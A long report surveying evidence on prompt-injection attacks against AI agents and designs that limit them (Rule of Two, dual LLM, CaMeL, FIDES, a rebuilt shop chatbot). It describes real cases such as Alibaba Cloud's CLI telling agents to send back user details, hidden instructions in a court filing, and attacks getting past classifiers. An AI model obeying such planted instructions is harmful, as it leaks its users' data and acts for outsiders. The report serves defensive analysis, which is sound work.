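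The fastest reported growth comes from Check Point, also a security vendor. Its *AI Has Crossed From Assistant to Operator* (2026) reports that detections of long, malicious prompt injections rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026, but gives no starting number. The rise could reflect more attacks, new customers, a better detector, or a few attackers sending the same text many times. It could also reflect a shift from short to long injections, with no increase in the total. The detected injections may not have succeeded, because the model may have ignored them or the product may have blocked them.

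Check Point's announcement also mentions a break-in at nine Mexican government agencies. The intruder used AI models as tools, which is a different problem from injecting instructions into the agencies' own AI.

The most closely examined attempt came from Alibaba Cloud. In early December 2026, a developer was using an AI agent with the company's official command-line program, which lets customers manage their servers by typing commands. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that after about an hour, some queries returned a long block of English text instead of the expected data. The text contained instructions for the agent to send back the computer's login name, the developer's email address, the address of the project's code, and the agent's task, instructions and tools.

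The developer checked whether someone had tampered with the connection. A separate program received the same response, but only when it identified itself exactly as the official tool did, and the connection used a valid Alibaba certificate. Another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour. IT之家's *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入？* reports that Alibaba Cloud then confirmed the text was its own. The company said frequent requests from an agent had triggered a security measure, and that it wanted the information only to recognise abuse more accurately.

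The company promised to use countermeasures only where it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop sending them as prompts. The developer supplied nothing, and there is no public evidence that any other agent did. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any data.

### What counts as an attack

Alibaba Cloud's response was prompt injection if "untrusted" means lacking authority over the agent. The developer trusted the company to run servers, but its replies were tool results, which have no authority to give an agent new tasks. The company's motive may have been defensive, but the text was an attempt to turn the developer's own agent against them.

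Many sites address AI systems without doing this. A notice asking AI systems not to read a page concerns the owner's own content, and an agent that complies gives away nothing belonging to its user. Unit 42's page on prompt injection begins with a note telling AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them. A search for text addressed to AI could flag that note, although it protects the agent's user. By contrast, Google found a site luring AI systems to a page that never finished loading. The site's owner may have wanted only to keep them away, but the method wastes the resources of whoever runs the agent.

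Jokes are harder to classify because their effect depends on the agent's permissions. In 2024 Kaspersky found a protest message that told AI systems to delete every file on the computer. Kaspersky considered it a joke because it seemed naive to imagine a model with both internet access and full control of a machine. In 2026 Google put similar commands in its malicious category, though it suspected that many were pranks or experiments. Programming agents can now run such commands, so a joke that was harmless when written may now be dangerous.

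Studies also label the same kind of joke differently. Khodayari and Acharya count requests for random numbers as offensive, while Signals Corps described most of the injection attempts in its scan as pranks. Combining Khodayari and Acharya's "offensive" total with Google's "malicious" trend would mix two definitions.

Before prompt injection, website owners hid extra keywords in white text on a white background to improve their search rankings. Search Engine Journal describes the same trick in a motion filed in a Connecticut lawsuit in July 2026, which contained tiny white text with instructions for any AI model processing the document to produce output that agreed with the filing. Advertisers and litigants may openly argue their case to a reader, but hidden instructions are meant to corrupt the summary the reader asked for, so they should be counted as attacks even though nothing is stolen.

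Researchers' decoys can inflate counts of real attacks. The Italian technology site IlSoftware.it describes AgentPwn, a research project that used a header to tell visiting agents to download and run a program. The program was a genuine security scanner, but an agent that obeyed would have run outside code on the instructions of an untrusted site. The test is useful because it closely resembles a real attack, but a detection tool that checks only wording could count it as one.

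Defenders have also begun to use prompt injection against attackers' agents. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) reports that Tracebit, which sells decoys to companies, hid short texts in fake credentials to trigger the safety rules of the model running an attacker's agent. Across 152 test runs, agents achieved at least one of their goals in 91% of runs without the text and 15% with it.

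Counting attacks requires judging both what the text would make the agent do and what its author intended. A phrase search can find the text but can't determine either.

### Confirmed successes and victims

| Source | Strongest evidence from outside its own tests | Sells protection |
|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and Acharya | Planted text | No |
| Securelist (Kaspersky) | Planted text | Yes |
| Google | Planted text | Yes |
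| Andrews (Signals Corps) | Planted text | Yes |
| Unit 42 | Planted text, some of it criminal | Yes |
| Infosecurity Magazine on Forcepoint | Planted text, some of it apparently criminal | Yes (Forcepoint) |
| Mascellino on Zscaler | Planted text with a criminal purpose | Yes (Zscaler) |
| Check Point | Detected attempts, without a count | Yes |
| Cloudflare | Attempts against its own live system | Yes |
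| The Hacker News on Alibaba Cloud | An attempt against a customer's agent | No |

None of these sources documents a measured loss or confirmed damage to a web application's users or owner. This does not rule out victims, because most of these researchers searched for suspicious text and did not examine the records of companies that might have been attacked.

A few attacks have succeeded without measured damage. Twitter users hijacked a recruitment bot in 2022. Securelist mentions a visitor who persuaded a car dealership's chatbot to sell a car for $1, though the dealership refused to honour the sale. Firecrawl, a company that sells web access for AI agents, describes a hidden prompt in a man's LinkedIn profile that changed how recruiters' messages addressed him. The evidence for such cases is usually public screenshots and anecdotes, and the people responsible mostly wanted to make a bot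 look foolish or amuse themselves.

*Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026) describes a small experiment that looked for signs of live agents obeying injected text. A personal website contained hidden instructions for visiting agents to contact a particular web address and give their names. In 11 days of April 2026, the address received 59 requests, 11 of which were tests. Some of the other 48 may have come from ordinary crawlers, which also visit addresses they find on a page, so a request counted as full confirmation only if it included the agent's name.

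### Why there are so few known victims

Attacks may be rare because they seldom gain the attacker anything. Much planted text may never reach a model. Common Crawl cites an Ahrefs study of 137,210 domains, which found that 28% published an llms.txt file and that 97% of those files received no requests. Ordinary pages get more visitors, but an attacker still needs an agent that reads the page, has useful permissions and follows the planted instruction.

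The fake licence that Zscaler reported shows how these conditions reduce the profit. Suppose 10,000 agents visit the page, 1% of them can make payments, and 15% of those obey, roughly the share of models that paid in Zscaler's test. The attacker receives 15 payments of $3, or $45. If 20% could pay, the income would be $900. The visitor numbers are invented, but they show why an attack hardly worth the trouble in 2025 might become profitable as more people give agents access to their money. Adding hidden text to an existing scam also costs almost nothing. The attacker used the fake documentation site to try to cheat human developers as well, and so did not depend on agents for income.

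The other explanation is that successful attacks leave few recognisable traces. To confirm a theft through the kettle chatbot, the owner would need to know which review the model read, what it then requested, and where the data went. But most chatbot plugins in Kaya and colleagues' survey didn't show owners the retrieved text, and an injected order lookup would look normal in the shop's records. If the customer's details were later used in a fraud, the owner would probably suspect a stolen password before suspecting a product review.

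Scans of public pages can't fill this gap. Common Crawl doesn't include emails like the one in EchoLeak or support tickets in a company's internal system. Even a public site can show different text to different visitors. Andrews found 139 sites with a header that recorded whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had. Signals Corps built a demonstration in which a server sent malicious instructions only to AI agents, without changing the page's HTML. A crawler that didn't look like one of those agents would have missed the instructions.

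Missing logs are a better explanation for the lack of documented data theft than for the lack of documented payment fraud. Someone whose agent sends $5,000 to a stranger can see the payment on a bank statement, even if the application kept no record of what the model read. The lack of documented payment fraud is therefore reasonable evidence that such attacks were rare, or rarely worked, up to late 2026. The lack of documented data theft is much weaker evidence, because stolen emails are still in the mailbox after they are copied. The scans of public web pages support the view that serious attempts are uncommon there. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for office assistants that read private mail and documents, even though researchers have repeatedly demonstrated working attacks on them.

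## Designs that limit what an injected instruction can do

The kettle shop can't be sure that its chatbot will ignore a planted review, but it can limit the damage if the chatbot obeys one. It should assume that any model that reads untrusted text may follow instructions in that text. Nobody can reliably tell from a model's output whether this has happened, so the shop should trust the output no more than the least trustworthy text the model has read. Ordinary code, which persuasive wording can't influence, should therefore decide which of the model's requests go ahead.

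*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives developers the rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must have no way to trigger a harmful action. The rule covers replies as well as tool calls, because a reply can contain a link that leaks data.

The argument for these designs requires only that an attack could succeed and that one success would do serious harm. Both can be true even though the best models now resist nearly every attack in some tests. A shop that risks nothing worse than a bad recommendation may not need these designs.

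Treating all output as tainted also overstates the risk, since most answers about a noisy kettle aren't influenced by a malicious sentence. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) concedes that this may be too cautious and mentions a method that works out which messages influenced an answer and generates it again from those alone. Without such a method, a developer can't trace an answer to particular parts of the context and has to assume it is tainted. That assumption is much too strict for a very short answer such as "yes" or "no", which may be wrong but can't carry an instruction to send email.

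Code enforces only the rules someone has written. If the shop allows order summaries to go to any address, its code will send one to an attacker every time.

The main objection to designs that stop outside text from influencing an agent's actions is that they remove part of its ability to read a message and work out what to do next, which is why people pay for an assistant. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues largely accept this. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees, and they recommend agents built for one application. That restriction takes little away from a shop chatbot but could remove most of the value of an executive's personal assistant.

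### Fixes for the chatbot plugins

Some of the flaws in website chatbots are easy to fix. Kaya and colleagues recommend that plugins keep the conversation history on a server or with the model provider, so that a visitor's browser can't supply a forged one. If a plugin has to keep the history in the browser, the server can sign each genuine message with a secret key and later reject any message without a valid signature. The signature should also cover the order of the messages, or a visitor could still delete or rearrange genuine ones.

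Plugins should put retrieved text in the tool role, which gave the best results in tests by Kaya and colleagues but didn't stop every attack. Plugins can also keep user-generated content (UGC) out of the chatbot's knowledge base, and the group wrote a program called UGCBuster to help with this. Websites usually put reviews and comments in their own HTML containers, so UGCBuster groups a page's text by its position in the HTML and has a language model look for signs of UGC, such as usernames, timestamps and question-and-answer threads. It then lists the containers that probably hold users' text so that the site's owner can exclude them.

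The researchers checked the results by hand on three pages from each of ten online shops. UGCBuster found the right containers, made one false identification, and cost about $0.05 per page. But no reviewer in this test was trying to avoid detection, and an attacker could try to write a review that UGCBuster's model would misclassify as the shop's own text. The conference committee that accepted the paper noted that it was unclear how secure the paper's defences were against strong adaptive attacks. A developer who already knows which container holds the reviews can exclude it by name, without using a model.

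The group's other defence was to have a language model rewrite each tool's instructions to include general warnings and specific rules, such as using only the Slack channel and topics the owner had chosen. Attack success rates fell by 40% to 75%. If these are relative reductions, the worst result for tool hijacking, 71%, would fall to between 18% and 43%.

The change of wording gives a useful gain, but restricting the plugin in code can work better here. The attack worked because the model filled in both the channel and the topic. If the plugin fixed the channel and accepted only topics from the owner's list, no wording could make it post a phishing link to the whole company.

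Kaya and colleagues reported the forged histories to the developers of all eight affected plugins in October 2024. Four replied within three days. The developer of the largest plugin moved the history to its server and introduced stricter system prompts that forbid coding, but left the default tool instructions weak. The developer of the second largest acknowledged the problem but objected that some workflows depend on editing earlier messages, and said "it's a delicate balance to address this issue." That plugin remained vulnerable, although it now logs a warning when it detects a forged message.

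A rule against all editing would break those workflows, but signatures would still let the plugin's own server edit a message and sign the new version. Only workflows that edit messages in the visitor's browser would have to change.

The other six developers did not fix the forgery problem. Kaya and colleagues also told the developers of the two largest plugins about the danger from reviews, and neither acted on it. They don't expect plugin developers to adopt stronger defences, which take more engineering and add to the cost of using a model. For a small shop, the choice of plugin may therefore matter more than any setting within it.

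### Narrow permissions and safe output

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent should hold only the permissions its current task needs. A valid login isn't enough, so OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells security teams to also check whom an agent is acting for and whether its task stays within permitted limits.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a furniture shop whose chatbot can file returns and cancel orders. They suggest requiring customers to log in when the chatbot attempts such an action, or having the software block access to every other customer's data for the whole session. Either measure stops one customer from cancelling another's order without limiting what honest customers can do.

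Narrow permissions can also limit what an agent reads. A booking assistant needs its user's free times, but not the contents of the calendar entries. If the calendar service returns only free times, instructions in an invitation's description never reach the model.

Per-user permissions still leave users' own data exposed to anyone who hijacks their assistant, so the application also has to control what the assistant sends out. Meta suggests that a travel assistant open only web addresses from trusted sources, because an address the agent puts together itself could contain stolen data. A shop can apply the same idea to its assistant's replies by removing images and allowing links only to its own product pages. Copilot's safeguards failed partly because they checked the wrong form of the text or checked it too late, so the shop should check the finished page before the browser loads anything.

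An agent can still leak data through permitted connections when connections to unknown servers are blocked. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a company that allows its agent to send email. An injected instruction can make the agent put confidential data in a plausible message, which looks like ordinary mail at the network level. To stop this, the software has to track where the message's contents came from.

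### Asking a person first

Confirmation lets a shop keep a risky function, provided that someone really considers each request.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and in each session replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

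Anthropic's automatic check, a classifier that reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed. Anthropic used these results to justify making the check the default, and the testers may have been less careful because none of their own work was at stake. Even so, the decline over a session is strong evidence against frequent confirmations. The classifier is a sensible replacement for requests that people approve without reading, but it is a learned defence, and Rehberger has since designed an attack that usually got past it.

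Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the difference must come from disagreements about how to do the work, but the size of the gap also suggests that people pay more attention to an occasional question about a whole task than to a stream of technical ones.

Even an attentive person can miss an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a hijacked email assistant could encode private data in a reply using invisible characters. A hijacked programming agent could add a malicious package to the code, then leave the user to install it when the program fails to run.

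The shop's code should generate the confirmation message, because a hijacked model could describe a payment to a stranger as a refund to the customer. The message should show the real recipient, amount and contents, and the customer should confirm with a button outside the chat.

### The Rule of Two in practice

Meta's Rule of Two helps a developer decide where confirmation is needed, because it requires supervision for any agent that combines untrustworthy input, sensitive access and the ability to change state or communicate externally. Meta's main example is an email assistant that needs all three, and it proposes three ways to remove one:

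- The assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends.
- It has no access to real data, for instance because it runs in a test environment.
- It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

The first version is vulnerable if an attacker takes over a friend's account, and the second is of little use to someone with a real inbox. Limiting mail to trusted recipients prevents most leaks to outsiders, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an attacker may instead want the assistant to ask a colleague to approve a dangerous request or ignore a security alert.

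Meta also allows an agent to change its configuration during a session. An agent could research a question on the web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal files. It has to lose that ability first because the web pages may already have hijacked it. A hijacked agent could still corrupt its answer, but it couldn't send the files anywhere.

Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and acknowledges that a design can satisfy it and still fail, for example when users approve warnings blindly. The rule also does not cover milder harms, such as false statements in a reply. Meta offers hypothetical examples and no measurements, so the rule is more useful for finding dangerous combinations early than for proving that a finished product is safe.

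### Six patterns for building agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six more detailed designs and apply them to ten case studies. They assess each design by reasoning about it rather than benchmarking it.

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Make the model pick a different action from the list, if the injection is in the user's request |
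| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads untrusted text | Change the contents of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which the application combines with the others | Falsify the answer for its own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text | Change the results that the first model passes on |
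| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then processes the untrusted text | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's words before the model writes its reply | Influence the earlier steps |

Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss. Under plan-then-execute, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and sending one email to the boss. A malicious invitation can't add a second email or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the body. The protection also depends on how much the planned tools can do. In one case study, the plan allows only searching for files and moving them, but an injection could still make the agent find confidential files and put them on a public network drive.

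An agent that follows such a plan can't adapt. For example, an assistant that answers questions from a database normally looks at the first results and decides whether it needs another query. It can't do this if untrusted data must not reach the planning model.

The action selector gives up more flexibility for stronger protection. Such a customer service chatbot might offer links to the customer's last order, the password page and the payment settings. It can't follow instructions hidden in a review because it never reads reviews, but it also can't help with requests its developer didn't foresee.

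Map-reduce suits reviews better. In the case study of a product recommender, a separate model reads each review and fills in fixed categories such as "good price" or "easy to use". Ordinary code can then count the results. A malicious reviewer can make their own review count as excellent, but they could do the same by writing a favorable review. They can't change how the system reads other reviews or rates other products.

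In the dual LLM design, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, the planning model has tools but never sees untrusted text. When a task requires something from an email, such as an address, the planning model calls a quarantined model, which has no tools, to extract it. Ordinary software stores the result in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can then use that name to request an email to the address without seeing the address itself.

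This protects the agent's choice of actions, but the data those actions use can still be wrong or confidential. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of agent designs, shows that an injection cannot add a tool call to a plain dual LLM agent, but it can make the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply, which the agent then sends as planned.

### Tracking where data came from

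Information-flow control addresses this weakness by labeling data and checking the labels before each tool call. Two systems published in 2025 apply this much older computer security technique to agents: CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, and Microsoft's FIDES, by Costa and colleagues.

FIDES uses two labels. The integrity label records whether data is trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from a mixture is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read text drawn from both:

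{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Ordinary code can apply two rules before a tool call. An action with serious consequences goes ahead only if the request and all its inputs are trusted. A message goes out only if every recipient is allowed to read everything in it. The second rule alone would let an attacker trigger an email, but not one that reveals a document to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

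Costa and colleagues normally apply these rules to tool calls and treat replies to the user as harmless. But EchoLeak sent data out through a reply, so an application that displays images would have to check replies too, which their design allows.

Labels alone make an agent nearly useless for some jobs. When the agent reads one outside email, its whole context becomes untrusted, and the code blocks every important action from then on. FIDES avoids this by putting untrusted results in variables, as in the dual LLM design, while leaving trusted results visible to the planning model. Suppose a user asks FIDES to check their three latest emails and add any requested meeting to the calendar:

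1. FIDES fetches the emails and stores their untrusted text in variables.
2. The planning model asks the quarantined model whether any email requests a meeting, and allows only "yes" or "no" as an answer.
3. The planning model reads this answer.
4. If it is "yes", the planning model asks for the date, time and participants in a fixed format, which go into another variable.
5. The planning model calls the calendar function with that variable, without seeing its contents.

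The code must make an exception in step 5, because an untrusted answer influenced the decision to create a meeting. FIDES can allow this for answers that carry very little information, such as one bit for "yes" or "no". An attacker can create a false meeting, but could achieve much the same by sending an invitation. The exception would be riskier if the quarantined model could also choose "forward this email", because a malicious email could then cause it to choose that option. A short list of answers is safe only if every action it can lead to is acceptable.

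CaMeL makes more of its decisions in advance than FIDES, which plans one step at a time and so can use trusted results to decide what to do next. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL's planning model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, tags every value and checks the developer's policies at each tool call.

### What the checks cost

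Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings. The table gives the results with GPT-4o, and the task columns show the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Agent | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
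| Ordinary, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks stopped the attacks even in an ordinary agent, and the variables recovered some of the lost usefulness. Even so, the average share of tasks completed across the four settings fell from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES with its checks on.

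FIDES loses fewer tasks with a better model. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, it completed 68% of the travel tasks with its checks on, up from 41% with GPT-4o, mainly because o1 handled the variables better. Costa and colleagues also report that FIDES with o1 did only 6.3% worse than an ordinary agent. Both agents ran with the checks off in that comparison, so it measures the effect of hiding data but not of blocking actions. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably fail fewer tasks by mishandling variables.

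A better model can't complete tasks that the rules forbid. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks the resulting payment because the file is untrusted. The right actions depended on what the agent read in about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks, compared with 5% of the office tasks. The objection about usefulness is strongest for tasks of this kind. A user who wants an agent to pay whatever an invoice asks for has given the invoice's author some control over the user's money, and no label can remove that control without changing the task.

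The zeros in the table also need careful interpretation. AgentDojo counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, but Costa and colleagues reclassified them after inspection, excluding actions that their policies allowed and attacks that only changed text. The test also had ideal labels, because the researchers marked a type of data as untrusted whenever at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A real developer has to decide which data is untrusted before seeing the attacks. However, rewording an attack would not get it past the checks themselves, because they depend on the labels and not on the content of the text.

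### What information-flow control leaves open

An injected email can still make the quarantined model write a false or empty summary, and the user may act on that summary even though the agent has sent nothing and called no forbidden tool. A stricter policy could require every input to be trusted, but then the agent could no longer send anyone a summary of outside mail.

An agent's choices can also reveal information. If an assistant alerts a contractor only when a company has signed a secret deal, the alert reveals the deal even if its text is harmless. FIDES doesn't prevent this kind of leak. CaMeL has a strict mode intended to prevent it by also tagging values that depend on such choices. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* leaves that mode out of its formal model.

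Researchers extended CaMeL in several ways in 2026. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* adapts the dual LLM design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. A basic limit of the approach is that, for some tasks, the planning model can't know the next step without seeing untrusted content. The adapted design restricts how the planner may call the quarantined model and adds redundancy, but leaves out CaMeL's policies on data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* covers multi-agent systems, where an instruction planted in a database can pass from one agent to another. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, to verify plans before they run.

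FIDES is closer to everyday use because Microsoft included it in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates it on an agent that sorts public bug reports on GitHub. One report contains an instruction to read a file of secrets and post it as a comment. The model may read the file, but FIDES blocks the comment because the file is labelled private and the comment function accepts only public data. Developers can instead have FIDES ask a person to approve the comment.

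As of May 2026, Microsoft still described the feature as experimental. Microsoft has also prototyped information-flow control for the command-line version of GitHub Copilot and for MCP, partly to reduce how often agents need a person's approval.

The released version treats data as trusted and public if a developer forgets to label its source. This default is convenient but dangerous, because an agent with missing labels looks protected when it isn't. Forgotten labels are plausible, since many of the plugins in Kaya and colleagues' survey gave reviews the same role as the shop's own instructions. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled data should count as untrusted instead. That would break more agents at first, but developers would notice the failures, whereas they might never notice a missing label under the current default.

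### The kettle shop rebuilt

The kettle shop's chatbot has a narrow job, so it doesn't need a full information-flow system. The shop can instead make a few changes to the code around the model, and the chatbot can still handle most customer requests.

| Function | Decision | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from the shop's product text | Keep unchanged | The text goes in a tool message |
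| Looking up an order | Keep unchanged | The shop's code takes the customer's identity from the login |
| Discussing reviews | Keep in a reduced form | A separate model sorts each review into fixed categories, and code counts them |
| Emailing an order summary | Keep in a reduced form | Code fills in a template and sends it to the address on the account |
| Cancelling or returning an order | Require confirmation | The customer presses a button next to the order and the amount |
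| Paying a refund outside the normal rules | Require confirmation | An employee approves it in the shop's own system |
| Emailing any text to any address | Remove | |
| Changing the account's email address | Remove | The customer does this on the account page after logging in again |
| Displaying images or outside links | Remove | Replies contain text and links to the shop's own pages |

The order lookup counts as unchanged only if the shop's code already works this way. Otherwise, the developer has to rewrite the function, although customers will see no difference.

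When a customer asks whether the steel kettle is noisy, the chatbot might now reply that 12 of 40 reviewers called it loud. The model that writes this reply receives only the counts. The model that reads the reviews has no tools and no access to orders, and code rejects any answer it gives outside the fixed categories. A review containing an instruction to email order details can therefore change at most one vote. Someone with 50 fake accounts could still distort the count, as was already possible before shops used chatbots.

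Customers lose some detail, since the chatbot can't summarise what reviewers thought of the handle if the shop has no category for handles. The shop's code can instead display the matching reviews beside the chat, properly encoded and without passing them to the chatbot's model. Reading the reviews takes customers longer than reading a summary, but it doesn't reveal anyone's order.

Product descriptions supplied by manufacturers are also outside text, even though they appear on the shop's own pages. An employee should review them before they enter the knowledge base, or the shop should process them like the reviews.

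A customer can still attack the chatbot directly or paste in someone else's malicious message. The chatbot might then write a school essay or say something embarrassing about the shop. It can't look up a stranger's order or send the customer's own order to an outsider, because it no longer has either function. The remaining risk is mostly to the shop's reputation and its bill for using the model, and a spending limit can cap the bill.

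The agent that orders stock needs a stricter design because it reads suppliers' emails and spends money. A quarantined model can extract the product, price and quantity in a fixed format. Code can then check that the supplier is on an approved list, compare the quantity with current stock and recent sales, and reject anything above a set limit. An employee approves the rest from the figures themselves, not from a model-written summary. This design prevents a supplier's email from making the agent buy 5,000 unwanted kettles, but the employee still has to notice if the email contains a slightly inflated price for 50.
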